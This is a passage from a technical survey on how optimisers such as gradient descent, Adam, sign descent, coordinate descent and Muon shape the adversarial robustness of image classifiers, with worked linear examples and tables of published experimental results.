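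These figures compare only a few hand-built networks, so they do not establish which solution either optimiser would reach. They do show that a preference for averaging is not specific to the ℓ2 norm, and that the same averaged network can be the best possible against one attacker and very weak against another.

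## When accuracy and robustness coexist on new data

On separable data, a linear classifier trained with the matching optimiser reaches perfect training accuracy and the largest robust radius R that any linear classifier can have on the training set. Every point within R of a training example gets that example's label. So if a new input is at distance r < R from a training example of its own class, the classifier labels it correctly, and an attacker needs a perturbation of at least R − r to change the label.

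In high dimensions, few new inputs are that close. In Faghri and colleagues' synthetic data, two inputs are typically about 14 apart in ℓ2 distance. R cannot exceed half the distance between the closest two examples with opposite labels, so new inputs almost always lie outside the guaranteed region. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Data that rule out having both

For some distributions, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in a simple setting in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a numerical example. In that example, the first coordinate of each input equals the label y with probability 0.9 and −y with probability 0.1. The other d coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 10y/√d and variance 1, so each one is only weakly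 correlated with y.

Suppose d is 10,000, so that each weak coordinate has a mean of 0.1 for positive examples. The average of the weak coordinates then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is almost never wrong. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move the mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 90% of the time, and no attack with a budget below 1 changes that.

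The same trade-off applies to every other classifier. After the attack, the weak coordinates look exactly like those of the opposite class, so an attacked example whose first coordinate is right looks like a clean example of the opposite class whose first coordinate is wrong. A classifier that labels the attacked example correctly must therefore mislabel the clean one. The attacked kind is nine times as common as the clean kind, so a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 9δ, or 9% when clean accuracy is 99%.

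This does not contradict the training-set guarantee, which is only that the radius is positive. On 1,000 training examples, the averaging classifier would typically have perfect accuracy and an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.07. The trade-off appears at a budget of 0.2.

Fitting the training data exactly can also reduce robustness. When some labels are wrong, this happens because the boundary has to bend around them. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser et al., 2021) reports that it can happen with correct labels too.

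The earlier dataset of 100 examples shows one way this can happen. It had 50 positive examples at (1, 0), 49 negative ones at (−1, 0) and one positive one at (−1, 1). Suppose new data come in the same proportions and the labels are always correct. The weights (1, 0) misclassify the rare example, but all the others are at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary, so robust accuracy at a budget of 0.8 is 99%. Classifying the rare example correctly as well requires a second weight larger than the first. The other 99 examples are then less than 0.71 from the boundary, so robust accuracy at 0.8 is at most 1%.

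That example covers every linear classifier without a constant term. Results for richer models are often narrower. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that earlier theory leaves open the possibility that other methods of fitting the data exactly are more robust.

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data than finding one that is only accurate. Khoury cites a result by Schmidt and colleagues that, for two Gaussian classes, a single example is enough to learn a linear classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy. The number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier, however, grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the input dimension.

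### A dataset that separates gradient descent from adaptive methods

The optimiser can also decide whether training finds such a classifier. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, showed this on a dataset that Wilson and colleagues had designed in 2017 to compare how well optimisers generalise. Its inputs have three kinds of coordinates:

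- The first coordinate is the label, +1 or −1.
- The second and third are always 1.
- Each example also has private coordinates, which are zero for every other example. A positive example has one private coordinate equal to 1, and a negative example has five.

Training starts with all weights at zero and minimises the squared loss. Wilson and colleagues showed that adaptive methods such as Adam then give every weight the same size. Up to scale, the first three weights are 1, and the weight on each private coordinate is the label of its example. A positive training example scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and a negative one scores −1 + 1 + 1 − 5 = −4. Dividing all the weights by 4 therefore fits every label exactly.

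A new example has private coordinates that never appeared in training, so their weights are zero. Before the division by 4, its score is 3 if it is positive and 1 if it is negative. Both scores are positive, so the adaptive classifier classifies every new example as positive, despite its perfect training accuracy.

Gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. With 100 examples of each class, the first weight is about 0.985 and all the others are about 0.005 in size. This classifier labels every new example correctly. (The adaptive solution requires slightly more positive examples than negative ones, but one extra positive example hardly changes the figures.) For a new positive example, the radii are:

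| Classifier | New examples it gets right | Radius in ℓ1 | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive methods | positive ones only | **3** | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Gradient descent | all | 1.01 | **1.00** | 0.25 |
| First coordinate only | all | 1 | **1** | **1** |

(Khoury's formula gives 0.13 for the adaptive ℓ2 radius, because his proof uses a perturbation slightly longer than the attacker needs.)

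The adaptive solution has a small ℓ∞ norm, but duality implies that it should be vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. As with sign descent, the damage from such an attack depends on ‖w‖₁, which is very large when 603 weights have the same size. Khoury found the last column surprising because he thought one might expect a small ℓ∞ norm to protect against these attacks. Against ℓ1 attacks, the adaptive classifier has three times the radius of the gradient descent classifier. On the training set, its ℓ1 radius is 4, the largest possible for any classifier of the form w·x.

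More training data makes the adaptive classifier less robust. Each training example adds coordinates that no other example uses, with full-sized weights, and an attacker can perturb all of them in any new input. Khoury proved that the adaptive classifier's ℓ2 robustness radius shrinks like 1/√n and its ℓ∞ radius like 1/n, while the corresponding radii for gradient descent approach 1 and 1/4.

He also pointed out that neither method finds the obvious solution, which uses only the first coordinate. Coordinate descent does, because the first coordinate helps on every example and so always has the steepest slope, which means only that weight changes until the fit is exact. As in the earlier theory, coordinate descent gives the best ℓ∞ radius.

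The dataset is artificial, and the private coordinates are an extreme version of features that help a model memorise individual examples. This example proves that the optimiser can affect accuracy and robustness on new data, but does not show how often this happens with real data.

### Khoury's experiments

Khoury then trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD, or gradient descent on mini-batches), with and without momentum, to the adaptive methods Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient, and Adagrad divides the gradient by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. For each method, he chose the settings that gave the most robust network on a validation set.

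His measure was robust accuracy averaged over all budgets from zero to a maximum. With ordinary training, the results were:

| Data and attack | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.22 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | **0.49** | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.02 | **0.06** | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.19** |

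Adaptive methods won two of the four comparisons. The abstract's claim that non-adaptive methods "consistently produce more robust models" fits the adversarial training results better than it fits these. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the best and worst methods were both versions of SGD. Each figure appears to come from a single trained network, so chance could explain many of these differences.

### SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets

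Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found a much clearer pattern. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and an 18-layer residual network on five other image datasets. They trained every network for 200 epochs without weight decay or batch normalisation, and used SGD without momentum. They tried a range of learning rates and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. They averaged the results over three runs.

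They tested each network on clean images, on images with Gaussian noise, and against a strong ensemble of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks that Croce and Hein had published in 2020. The table gives accuracy in per cent, in the order SGD / Adam / RMSProp, at one of the three budgets they tried for each attack:

| Dataset | Clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 / 98.9 | 66.3 / 54.7 / 50.0 (ε = 1) | 31.5 / 8.8 / 7.3 (ε = 0.1) |
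| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2 / 91.0 / 91.2 | 24.3 / 6.0 / 15.9 (ε = 0.5) | 22.3 / 5.3 / 16.3 (ε = 0.03) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | 37.6 / 29.6 / 25.5 (ε = 0.2) | 21.3 / 13.9 / 14.0 (ε = 2/255) |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.8 / 61.1 / 60.4 | 12.9 / 7.1 / 10.5 (ε = 0.2) | 5.6 / 2.5 / 3.5 (ε = 2/255) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 63.6 / 57.8 / 57.9 (ε = 0.2) | 49.8 / 47.5 / 46.3 (ε = 2/255) |
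| Caltech101 | 70.8 / 72.3 / 73.8 | 47.0 / 44.5 / 11.3 (ε = 1) | 27.9 / 22.0 / 1.9 (ε = 2/255) |
| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 44.1 / 31.5 / 30.3 (ε = 1) | 14.3 / 6.2 / 6.2 (ε = 2/255) |

Clean accuracy differs by at most three percentage points between optimisers, and SGD is usually slightly behind. Under attack, SGD is the most accurate in every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. Results under noise are similar. On Imagenette with a noise variance of 0.05, SGD kept 67.2% accuracy, compared with 29.1% for Adam and 28.3% for RMSProp.

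Ma and colleagues write that SGD was the most robust against all three kinds of perturbation on every dataset. Their full results contain a few exceptions, all at the mildest setting of a perturbation, where the networks differ little. For example, RMSProp did slightly better than SGD on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 (28.9% against 28.5%).

The experiments did not include ℓ1 attacks. In a linear model, Adam should do better than SGD only against ℓ1 attacks, so these experiments cannot show whether the pairing of optimisers and threat norms carries over to deep networks.

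### Frequencies the task does not need

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to information in the images that is irrelevant to the labels. They used the discrete cosine transform to express each image as a sum of cosine patterns. In natural images, most of the energy is in the low frequencies. When they removed more than half of the patterns from the training images, either the weakest or the highest-frequency ones, the trained networks still classified the original test images well.

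A network can therefore fit the data while giving these irrelevant frequencies almost any weight. To test whether the optimisers differ in the weight they give them, Ma and colleagues divided the spectrum into ten bands and added noise of equal size to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by similar amounts for all three optimisers. As the frequency increased, the noise soon stopped affecting the SGD networks but continued to harm the Adam and RMSProp networks. On CIFAR-100, the latter two were especially vulnerable in the middle and upper-middle bands.

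A linear regression model with three-pixel inputs shows how this can happen. The three frequency patterns are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), each rescaled to length 1. The inputs contain varying amounts of the first two patterns but never the third, so the weight on the third has no effect on clean predictions.

Every step of gradient descent is a combination of inputs, so it never changes the weight on the third pattern. Sign descent, which Ma and colleagues use as a simpler stand-in for Adam and RMSProp, can change it. Suppose the gradient step is (3, 1, −1). Its dot product with the third pattern is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Sign descent keeps only the signs, (1, 1, −1), whose dot product with the pattern is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. It therefore gives weight to a pattern that never occurs in the data. Later steps do not remove this weight, because it does not affect the clean error.

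In their numerical example, the correct weights on the first two patterns are 5 and 10, and training starts near zero. Both methods come close to these values and predict clean data almost perfectly. Under an ℓ2 attack, the expected squared error of sign descent is 1.146 times that of gradient descent. That corresponds to a weight of about −4.3 on the unused pattern. Converting the solutions back to pixels lets us compare other attacks as well:

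| Method | Pixel weights | Largest change from an ℓ1 attack of size 1 | From an ℓ2 attack | From an ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (10.0, 2.9, −4.2) | 10.0 | **11.2** | **17.0** |
| Sign descent | (8.2, 6.4, −5.9) | **8.2** | 12.0 | 20.5 |

As in the Wilson–Khoury dataset, sign descent is less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks but more robust to ℓ1 attacks. It does better against ℓ1 attacks because the unused pattern makes the pixel weights more equal in size, which lowers the largest one. Ma and colleagues analyse only ℓ2 attacks in this model, so they present sign descent's solution as simply less robust.

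The difference in ℓ2 is also small. An attack changes the output by only 7% more under sign descent, far less than the gaps between the deep networks would suggest. The proof covers only three dimensions, and a model with thousands of unused frequencies could behave differently. The proof also assumes that training starts near zero and that the first frequency has more than three times the variance of the second.

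Gradient descent does not always produce a robust model here either. It leaves the weights on unused frequencies at their starting values, so a random start can make the model fragile if there are many such frequencies. Starting at exactly zero avoids this in a linear model.

### Measuring the sensitivity of the networks

To connect this model with deep networks, Ma and colleagues estimated each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. The exact constant is intractable to compute for large networks, so they multiplied the constants of the individual layers to get an upper bound. This bound was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets. On MNIST, it was 3.8 for SGD, 5.8 for Adam and 6.2 for RMSProp.

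Differences in the bound do not closely match differences in robustness. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, a difference of less than 4%. Yet SGD's accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of perturbation, was 55.7%, compared with 45.3% for Adam. On SVHN and Imagenette, RMSProp had a smaller bound than Adam but also slightly lower average robust accuracy.

A more basic problem is that rescaling the last layer's weights changes the constant but not the network's predictions, with or without an attack. Robustness depends on how large the margin (the correct class's lead in score over the other classes) is relative to the network's sensitivity. In the regression model, the targets fix the scale, so the norm of the weights is enough to compare solutions. In classification, Ma and colleagues would also need to measure margins to show that lower sensitivity explains SGD's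 advantage.

### Other explanations for the gap

Tuning could account for part of the gap. Ma and colleagues chose learning rates by clean accuracy, and two rates with similar clean accuracy may give different robustness. Khoury chose settings by robustness and found no consistent advantage for SGD under ordinary training. His networks, training times and measure of robustness also differed, so we cannot attribute the disagreement to tuning alone. Reporting robustness for every learning rate, with several runs of each, would help settle this.

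People often train with weight decay, but Ma and colleagues turned it off for all three optimisers, so their results do not show whether the gap would persist with it. In the three-pixel model, weight decay would shrink the leftover starting weight to zero under gradient descent, because no gradient opposes the decay. Under sign descent, later steps could keep adding to the unused pattern. Weight decay could therefore narrow or widen the gap.

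Momentum seems to matter less. SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 was 20.2% with a momentum of 0.9 and 21.3% without momentum. On Imagenette, momentum increased accuracy under the ℓ2 attack at ε = 1 from 44.1% to 49.2%.

The architecture can matter more than the optimiser. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from each mini-batch, left SGD ahead in most comparisons but made the networks much easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, adding it to the SGD network lowered accuracy at 2/255 from 21.3% to 9.1%, while switching from SGD to Adam without batch normalisation lowered accuracy only to 13.9%.

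Ma and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took a model pretrained with Adam and retrained only its final layers on Imagenette, using SGD, Adam or RMSProp. All three versions had at least 99% clean accuracy, but under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell to 1.3% with SGD, 0.7% with Adam and 0.8% with RMSProp. Since most of each network was identical, this is little evidence about transformers trained with SGD from the start. Results from an audio classifier for spoken commands supported the main finding more strongly. Its clean accuracy was about 85% with every optimiser, and under a small ℓ∞ attack it was 36.7% with SGD, 29.2% with Adam and 31.0% with RMSProp. However, all three used an initial learning rate of 0.1, which is very high for Adam.

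Weak attacks are a less likely explanation for SGD's lead, because the attack ensemble is strong and the lead appears at several budgets. But the budgets are small, and at 4/255, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.9% for SGD, 0.2% for Adam and 0.3% for RMSProp. By comparison, one of Khoury's adversarially trained networks had 45% accuracy at 8/255.

Two recent papers provide indirect evidence. *Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) compared SGD and Adam on noisy test data in four tasks: recognising digits, classifying tuberculosis images, outlining lungs and detecting malaria cells. SGD always had lower error than Adam under noise, and the gap almost always widened as the noise increased. In a linear model, noise changes the score by an amount proportional to ‖w‖₂, so a model that is more robust to noise is also more robust to ℓ2 attacks. A deep network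 can be robust to noise without being robust to attacks. The vision transformers, for example, kept about 90% accuracy under heavy noise but failed against tiny adversarial perturbations.

*Generalist++* (2025) did use adversarial attacks, but its comparison involved networks trained on attacked examples. Training those networks with Adam instead of SGD noticeably reduced their robustness, while training a network on clean images with Adam gave the best clean accuracy. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' results but does not replicate them, because those results came from ordinary training.

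### Conditions for having both

If some weights u with ‖u‖* = 1 give every input from the distribution a score of at least γ > 0, then the linear classifier with those weights is accurate on all new data and has a robust radius of γ. No such u exists for the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' example.

Now rescale the trained weights w so that ‖w‖* = 1, and let B be the largest threat norm of any input. Replacing u by w changes a score by at most B‖w − u‖*, so for every new input

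y w·x ≥ γ − B‖w − u‖*.

If ‖w − u‖* is below γ/B, the trained classifier labels every new input correctly, with a robust radius of at least the right-hand side. This guarantee requires training to end close to a robust classifier, with distance measured in the dual of the threat norm.

The Wilson–Khoury dataset illustrates the condition for ℓ2 attacks. The vector u is nonzero only in the first coordinate, γ is 1, and B is √8, the length of a negative example. With 100 examples per class, gradient descent ends at a distance of 0.12 from u. This guarantees a radius of at least 0.65 on new data, and the actual radius is 0.98. The distance shrinks like 1/√n, so the guarantee improves with more data. Adaptive methods end at a distance of 1.39, which is too far for the condition to guarantee any radius.

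The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For ℓ∞ attacks on the same dataset, the gradient descent solution is too far from u to satisfy it but still has a radius of about 0.25 on every new example. In general, the number of training examples needed depends on the distribution and on properties of u, such as how many coordinates it uses.

A non-linear network may not learn a robust solution even when one exists. Faghri and colleagues cite a problem by Gilmer and colleagues in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres. A two-layer network can classify these data perfectly and robustly, but gradient descent with a random start and finite data does not find such a network. The earlier theorems on clustered data show a similar failure for ReLU networks. No comparable theorem covers the image networks in these experiments. The SGD networks of Ma and colleagues were more robust than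 the alternatives at small perturbation budgets, but on CIFAR-10 they had 90% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at 4/255.

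## How much the optimiser still matters under adversarial training

Deep networks trained only on clean images fail at standard attack budgets whichever optimiser trains them, so people who need robustness train on attacked examples. Adversarial training puts the threat norm into the loss, but the optimiser still matters as long as ε is below R, the largest robust radius that any linear classifier can have on the training set. In that range, the loss does not determine a unique classifier, so the optimiser still affects which one training reaches.

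### The smallest weights that resist every attack

For a linear classifier, the lowest score that the attacker can force on example i is yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual of the threat norm. Call this the attacked score. With the exponential loss, adversarial training minimises L, the sum of exp(−attacked score) over the examples. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ makes the smallest attacked score as large as possible relative to that norm:

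min over i of (yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖*) / ‖w‖ → γ,

where γ is the largest value that any weights can reach. The attacker determines the norm in the numerator and the optimiser determines the one in the denominator. The proof needs only one new step compared with ordinary training. Let u be weights of norm 1 that reach γ. Moving w along u raises the clean score of example i at the rate yᵢ u·xᵢ. By the triangle inequality, it raises ‖w‖* at a rate of at most ‖u‖*. Every attacked score therefore rises at a rate of at least γ, and the loss falls at a rate of at least γL. From there, the earlier argument applies with attacked scores in place of clean ones.

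Tsilivis and colleagues assume infinitely small steps, because a norm has corners where it has no gradient. (Their theorem as printed also includes ε = R, but the proof needs the loss to go to zero, which cannot happen there.)

Rescaling the weights turns this into a minimum-norm problem. Training finds the smallest weights, measured in the optimiser's own norm, that give every perturbed training point a score of at least 1. Li, Fang and colleagues, in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, the 2020 conference version of their work on adversarial training, had already proved this for gradient descent. They also showed that gradient descent's solution has the same direction as the solution of

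minimise ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖* subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example,

for some λ that depends on ε. The optimiser and the attacker each contribute a norm, and the attacker's norm counts for more as ε grows.

If the optimiser maximises the margin in the same norm that bounds the attack, adversarial training does not change the limit. Dividing the attacked score by the dual norm ‖w‖* gives the ordinary margin minus ε, and subtracting a constant does not change which weights are best. Coordinate descent therefore reaches the same ℓ∞ radius with or without ℓ∞ attacks, and gradient descent converges to the same classifier with or without ℓ2 attacks.

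The attacks can still make training faster. Suppose the only training example lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the origin, and gradient descent starts from zero with tiny steps. At ε = 0.95, each unit of weight raises the attacked score by only 0.05, so the loss falls slowly and the gradient stays large. After a training time of one million (the number of steps times the learning rate), the weights have a norm of about 156, compared with 14 in ordinary training, and the clean loss is about 10⁻⁶⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶. With many examples, larger weights also reduce the influence of the starting point and the early steps. Li and colleagues proved that the error in direction after T steps can shrink roughly like 1/√T instead of 1/log T if the user sets ε close enough to R for the planned number of steps. For other threat norms, they proved only the slower rate.

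*Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Lyu and Zhu, 2022) extended the theory to homogeneous networks. As Tsilivis and colleagues restate the theorem, it covers gradient flow and assumes that the attacked loss goes to zero and that the worst perturbation of each example stays the same when we multiply all the parameters by a constant. Under these assumptions, the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of minimising ‖θ‖₂² subject to every perturbed training point having a score of at least 1.

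Adversarial training removes part of the problem with non-linear networks. In ordinary training, a KKT point could be far more fragile than other networks that fit the same data. In adversarial training, every KKT point satisfies the constraints, so the network withstands all perturbations up to ε on the training set. It may still fail against larger perturbations or on new data.

### The point (3, 4) under ℓ∞ attacks

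A single training point, (3, 4) with label +1, shows how the optimiser's influence weakens. If both weights are positive, an ℓ∞ attacker lowers both coordinates by ε, so gradient descent treats the point as (3 − ε, 4 − ε) and converges to that direction. This holds until ε reaches 3, when the attacker can cancel the first coordinate. Beyond 3, any weight on the first coordinate lowers the attacked score, so gradient descent converges to (0, 1).

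| Training ε | Direction found by gradient descent | Radius in ℓ∞ | Radius in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 3.57 | **5** |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 3.60 | 4.99 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3.67 | 4.92 |
| 2.5 | (1, 3) | 3.75 | 4.74 |
| 3 to just under 4 | (0, 1) | **4** | 4 |

Coordinate descent finds (0, 1) at every ε below 4, including zero. Sign descent finds (1, 1), which has an ℓ∞ radius of 3.5, until ε passes 3. It then switches to (0, 1). In the mixed problem, the coefficient λ for gradient descent is 0 when ε = 0, 0.89 when ε = 2, and 3 when ε = 3.

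The optimisers can differ much more when there are more coordinates. For the earlier point with one coordinate of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, R is 1. After training at ε = 0.05, the ℓ∞ radius is 1 for coordinate descent, 0.24 for gradient descent and 0.11 for sign descent. All three have perfect robust accuracy on the training set at this ε, so that measure doesn't show the ninefold difference in radius. With training at ε = 0.1, the attacker can cancel the hundred small coordinates, and gradient descent reaches the full radius of 1.

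All three optimisers are guaranteed a radius of at least ε, so their radii can differ less as ε approaches R. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that all algorithms return the same solution at ε = R, but their lemma shows only that every remaining separator has the largest radius. Several separators can tie, as the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) do for the point (1, 1).

### When a small ℓ1 norm helps on new data

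A larger radius on the training set does not guarantee higher robust accuracy on new data. Yin and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues recommended keeping the weights small in the dual of the threat norm, which is ‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues later found that the best choice of norm also depends on how many coordinates matter.

They assume that a "teacher", a linear classifier with weights v, labels every input and all its perturbations within ε correctly. They then bound the robust error on new data of a classifier that has the largest attacked margin in either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 weight norm. With n training examples, d coordinates and ℓ∞ attacks, and leaving out constants and a term that is the same for both, the bounds are

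- for ℓ1: (‖v‖₁ · max‖x‖∞ · √log d + ε‖v‖₁)/√n
- for ℓ2: (‖v‖₂ · max‖x‖₂ + ε√d·‖v‖₂)/√n

The attack adds the second term in each bound. The ℓ2 bound has an extra factor of √d because limiting ‖w‖₂ controls ‖w‖₁ only indirectly.

Call a vector k-sparse if about k of its coordinates are nonzero and dense if most of them are, with typical nonzero entries of a fixed size. This gives four cases, in which every bound is also divided by √n:

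| Teacher | Data | Bound for ℓ1 | Bound for ℓ2 | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√log d + εd | d + εd | ℓ2 slightly at small ε, similar at larger ε |
| k-sparse | Dense | k√log d + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | ℓ1 |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√log d + εd | √(kd) + εd | ℓ2 |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√log d + εk | k + ε√(kd) | similar at ε = 0, ℓ1 as ε grows |

A small ℓ1 norm therefore helps most when few coordinates determine the label. With 512 coordinates and a teacher that uses 4 of them, the attack term is about 45ε for ℓ2 and 4ε for ℓ1. If the teacher is dense, ‖v‖₁ is about √d times ‖v‖₂, so limiting the ℓ1 norm does not reduce the attack term. Sparse data can then favour ℓ2 because each input has a small norm. This could happen with text, where a document contains few of the words in the vocabulary but every word provides some evidence about the label.

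The bounds are useful for comparing the two norms but not for predicting error rates. In the dense case with 512 coordinates and 1,000 examples, d/√n is about 16, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bounds are also upper limits, so the classifier with the smaller bound may still have the larger error.

### Simulations with linear models

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these cases on synthetic data with 512 coordinates and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. They compared coordinate descent, gradient descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal network, which, like coordinate descent, favours a small ‖w‖₁. They trained against ℓ∞ attacks with ε below R.

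In ordinary training with a sparse teacher and dense data, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already had smaller gaps than gradient descent between robust accuracy on the training set and on new data. Their advantage grew under adversarial training at ε = R/4, as the bounds suggest.

With a dense teacher and dense data, all three methods did about equally well in ordinary training, but under adversarial training with few examples, the gap for gradient descent was over 20 percentage points larger than for the other two. The bounds predict similar results for the two norms here, so they did not predict the largest effect. With a dense teacher and sparse data, gradient descent could still generalise better under attack.

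In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, coordinate descent's average advantage over gradient descent grew as ε increased from zero to R/4. The advantage must disappear again near R, where the methods agree. In the dense case at ε = R/2, gradient descent generalised better on clean inputs while coordinate descent did better under attack, so choosing the matching optimiser did not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

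These results come from finite training runs, which Tsilivis and colleagues stopped at a training loss of 0.001 or after 200,000 iterations, whichever came first. They started the diagonal network at a very small scale so that its bias towards a small ‖w‖₁ would appear before training stopped. They found coordinate descent hard to run at large ε, even for linear models. With sparse data and 1,024 examples, R was so small that training converged slowly and robust training accuracy stayed just below 100%.

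### Sign descent and gradient descent on MNIST

Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent on neural networks. Coordinate descent would have been the natural choice against ℓ∞ attacks, but it is impractical for large models because it changes one weight at a time.

Their first network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no biases, so it was homogeneous. They trained it to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart using small random subsets of MNIST, some with only 100 images. The two optimisers had similar test accuracy in ordinary training. In adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test images, averaged over three random seeds.

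The linear theory would suggest the opposite, because sign descent gives linear classifiers poor protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues expected the two optimisers to find different solutions but did not predict which would be more robust.

The order was reversed in convolutional networks, where gradient descent had higher robust test accuracy than sign descent. Its lead grew with larger ε and fewer training images. These experiments used all ten digits and an architecture from Mądry and colleagues with biases in its final layers. Gradient descent also led in ordinary training with 10,000 images, but the researchers attribute this to sign descent becoming unstable near the end.

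Tsilivis and colleagues compare the reversal to linear models, where changing the parameterisation can change the bias of the same optimiser. This may explain the reversal, but any of several other differences between the two experiments could also have contributed. The first had two classes, the exponential loss, very small starting weights and one learning rate for both optimisers. The second had ten classes, the cross-entropy loss, standard starting weights and a learning rate of 0.1 for gradient descent but 0.0001 for sign descent.

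### SGD, AdamW, Muon and SAM in larger networks

In a larger comparison in 2026, Yan and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with SGD, AdamW and Muon, which sets the non-zero singular values of each matrix update to about one. The training attacks could change each image by up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in ℓ2 or 12 in ℓ1. Some networks were trained against only one kind of attack, and others against a mixture, with either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks in each mini-batch.

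After 100 epochs, they tested each network against all three kinds of attack. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every one of them. They report results for the last epoch and for the "best" checkpoint, the one with the highest ℓ∞ robustness on a small validation set during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best checkpoints, in the order SGD / AdamW / Muon:

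| Network | Parameters | ℓ∞ accuracy after ℓ∞ training | Union accuracy after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | **45.8** / 39.6 / 43.9 | **40.4** / 36.5 / 39.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 44.1 / 42.5 / **46.7** | 37.7 / 37.2 / **37.9** |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 193 million | 41.1 / 42.6 / **46.6** | 36.5 / 34.7 / **39.2** |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 86 million | **31.0** / 12.1 / 30.4 | **29.6** / 12.0 / 27.0 |
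| ViT-L (transformer) | 303 million | **34.3** / 12.9 / 31.8 | **32.5** / 11.2 / 28.2 |

SGD was best on the smallest convolutional network and on both transformers, while Muon was best on the two wide networks. AdamW did worst in nine of the ten comparisons. Earlier work also found adaptive methods less suitable for adversarial training, but on the transformers AdamW had trouble learning the task at all. Its ViT-B network trained on ℓ∞ attacks classified only 17.9% of clean images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. That network's low robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which solution AdamW tends to reach among those that fit the data.

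The kind of attack used in training usually mattered far more than the optimiser. Under ℓ1 attacks, a PreActResNet-18 trained with SGD on ℓ1 attacks had 53.1% accuracy, while one trained with SGD on ℓ∞ attacks had 8.1%. Training on ℓ∞ attacks with Muon instead of SGD raised accuracy under ℓ1 attacks only to 10.2%.

The networks also did not show the pairing of optimisers and attacks found in linear models. Idealised Adam resists ℓ1 attacks best in a linear model, but among the networks trained on ℓ1 attacks, AdamW never had the highest accuracy against them at either checkpoint. The linear theory does not strictly predict that AdamW would do best here, because the training attacks also influence the solution.

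Yan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on two of the networks. Before each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights do not raise the loss much. On WideResNet-34-10 with mixed training, SAM reached a union accuracy of 40.6%, compared with 37.9% for Muon. On ViT-B, SAM reached 28.0%, between Muon's 27.0% and SGD's 29.6%.

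SAM needs two gradients for every update, but this adds little to the total time of adversarial training, most of which goes to the attacks. In one comparison on WideResNet-34-10, SAM took 12% longer than Muon. Muon took about 1% longer than SGD on the largest convolutional network, where each run lasted over two days.

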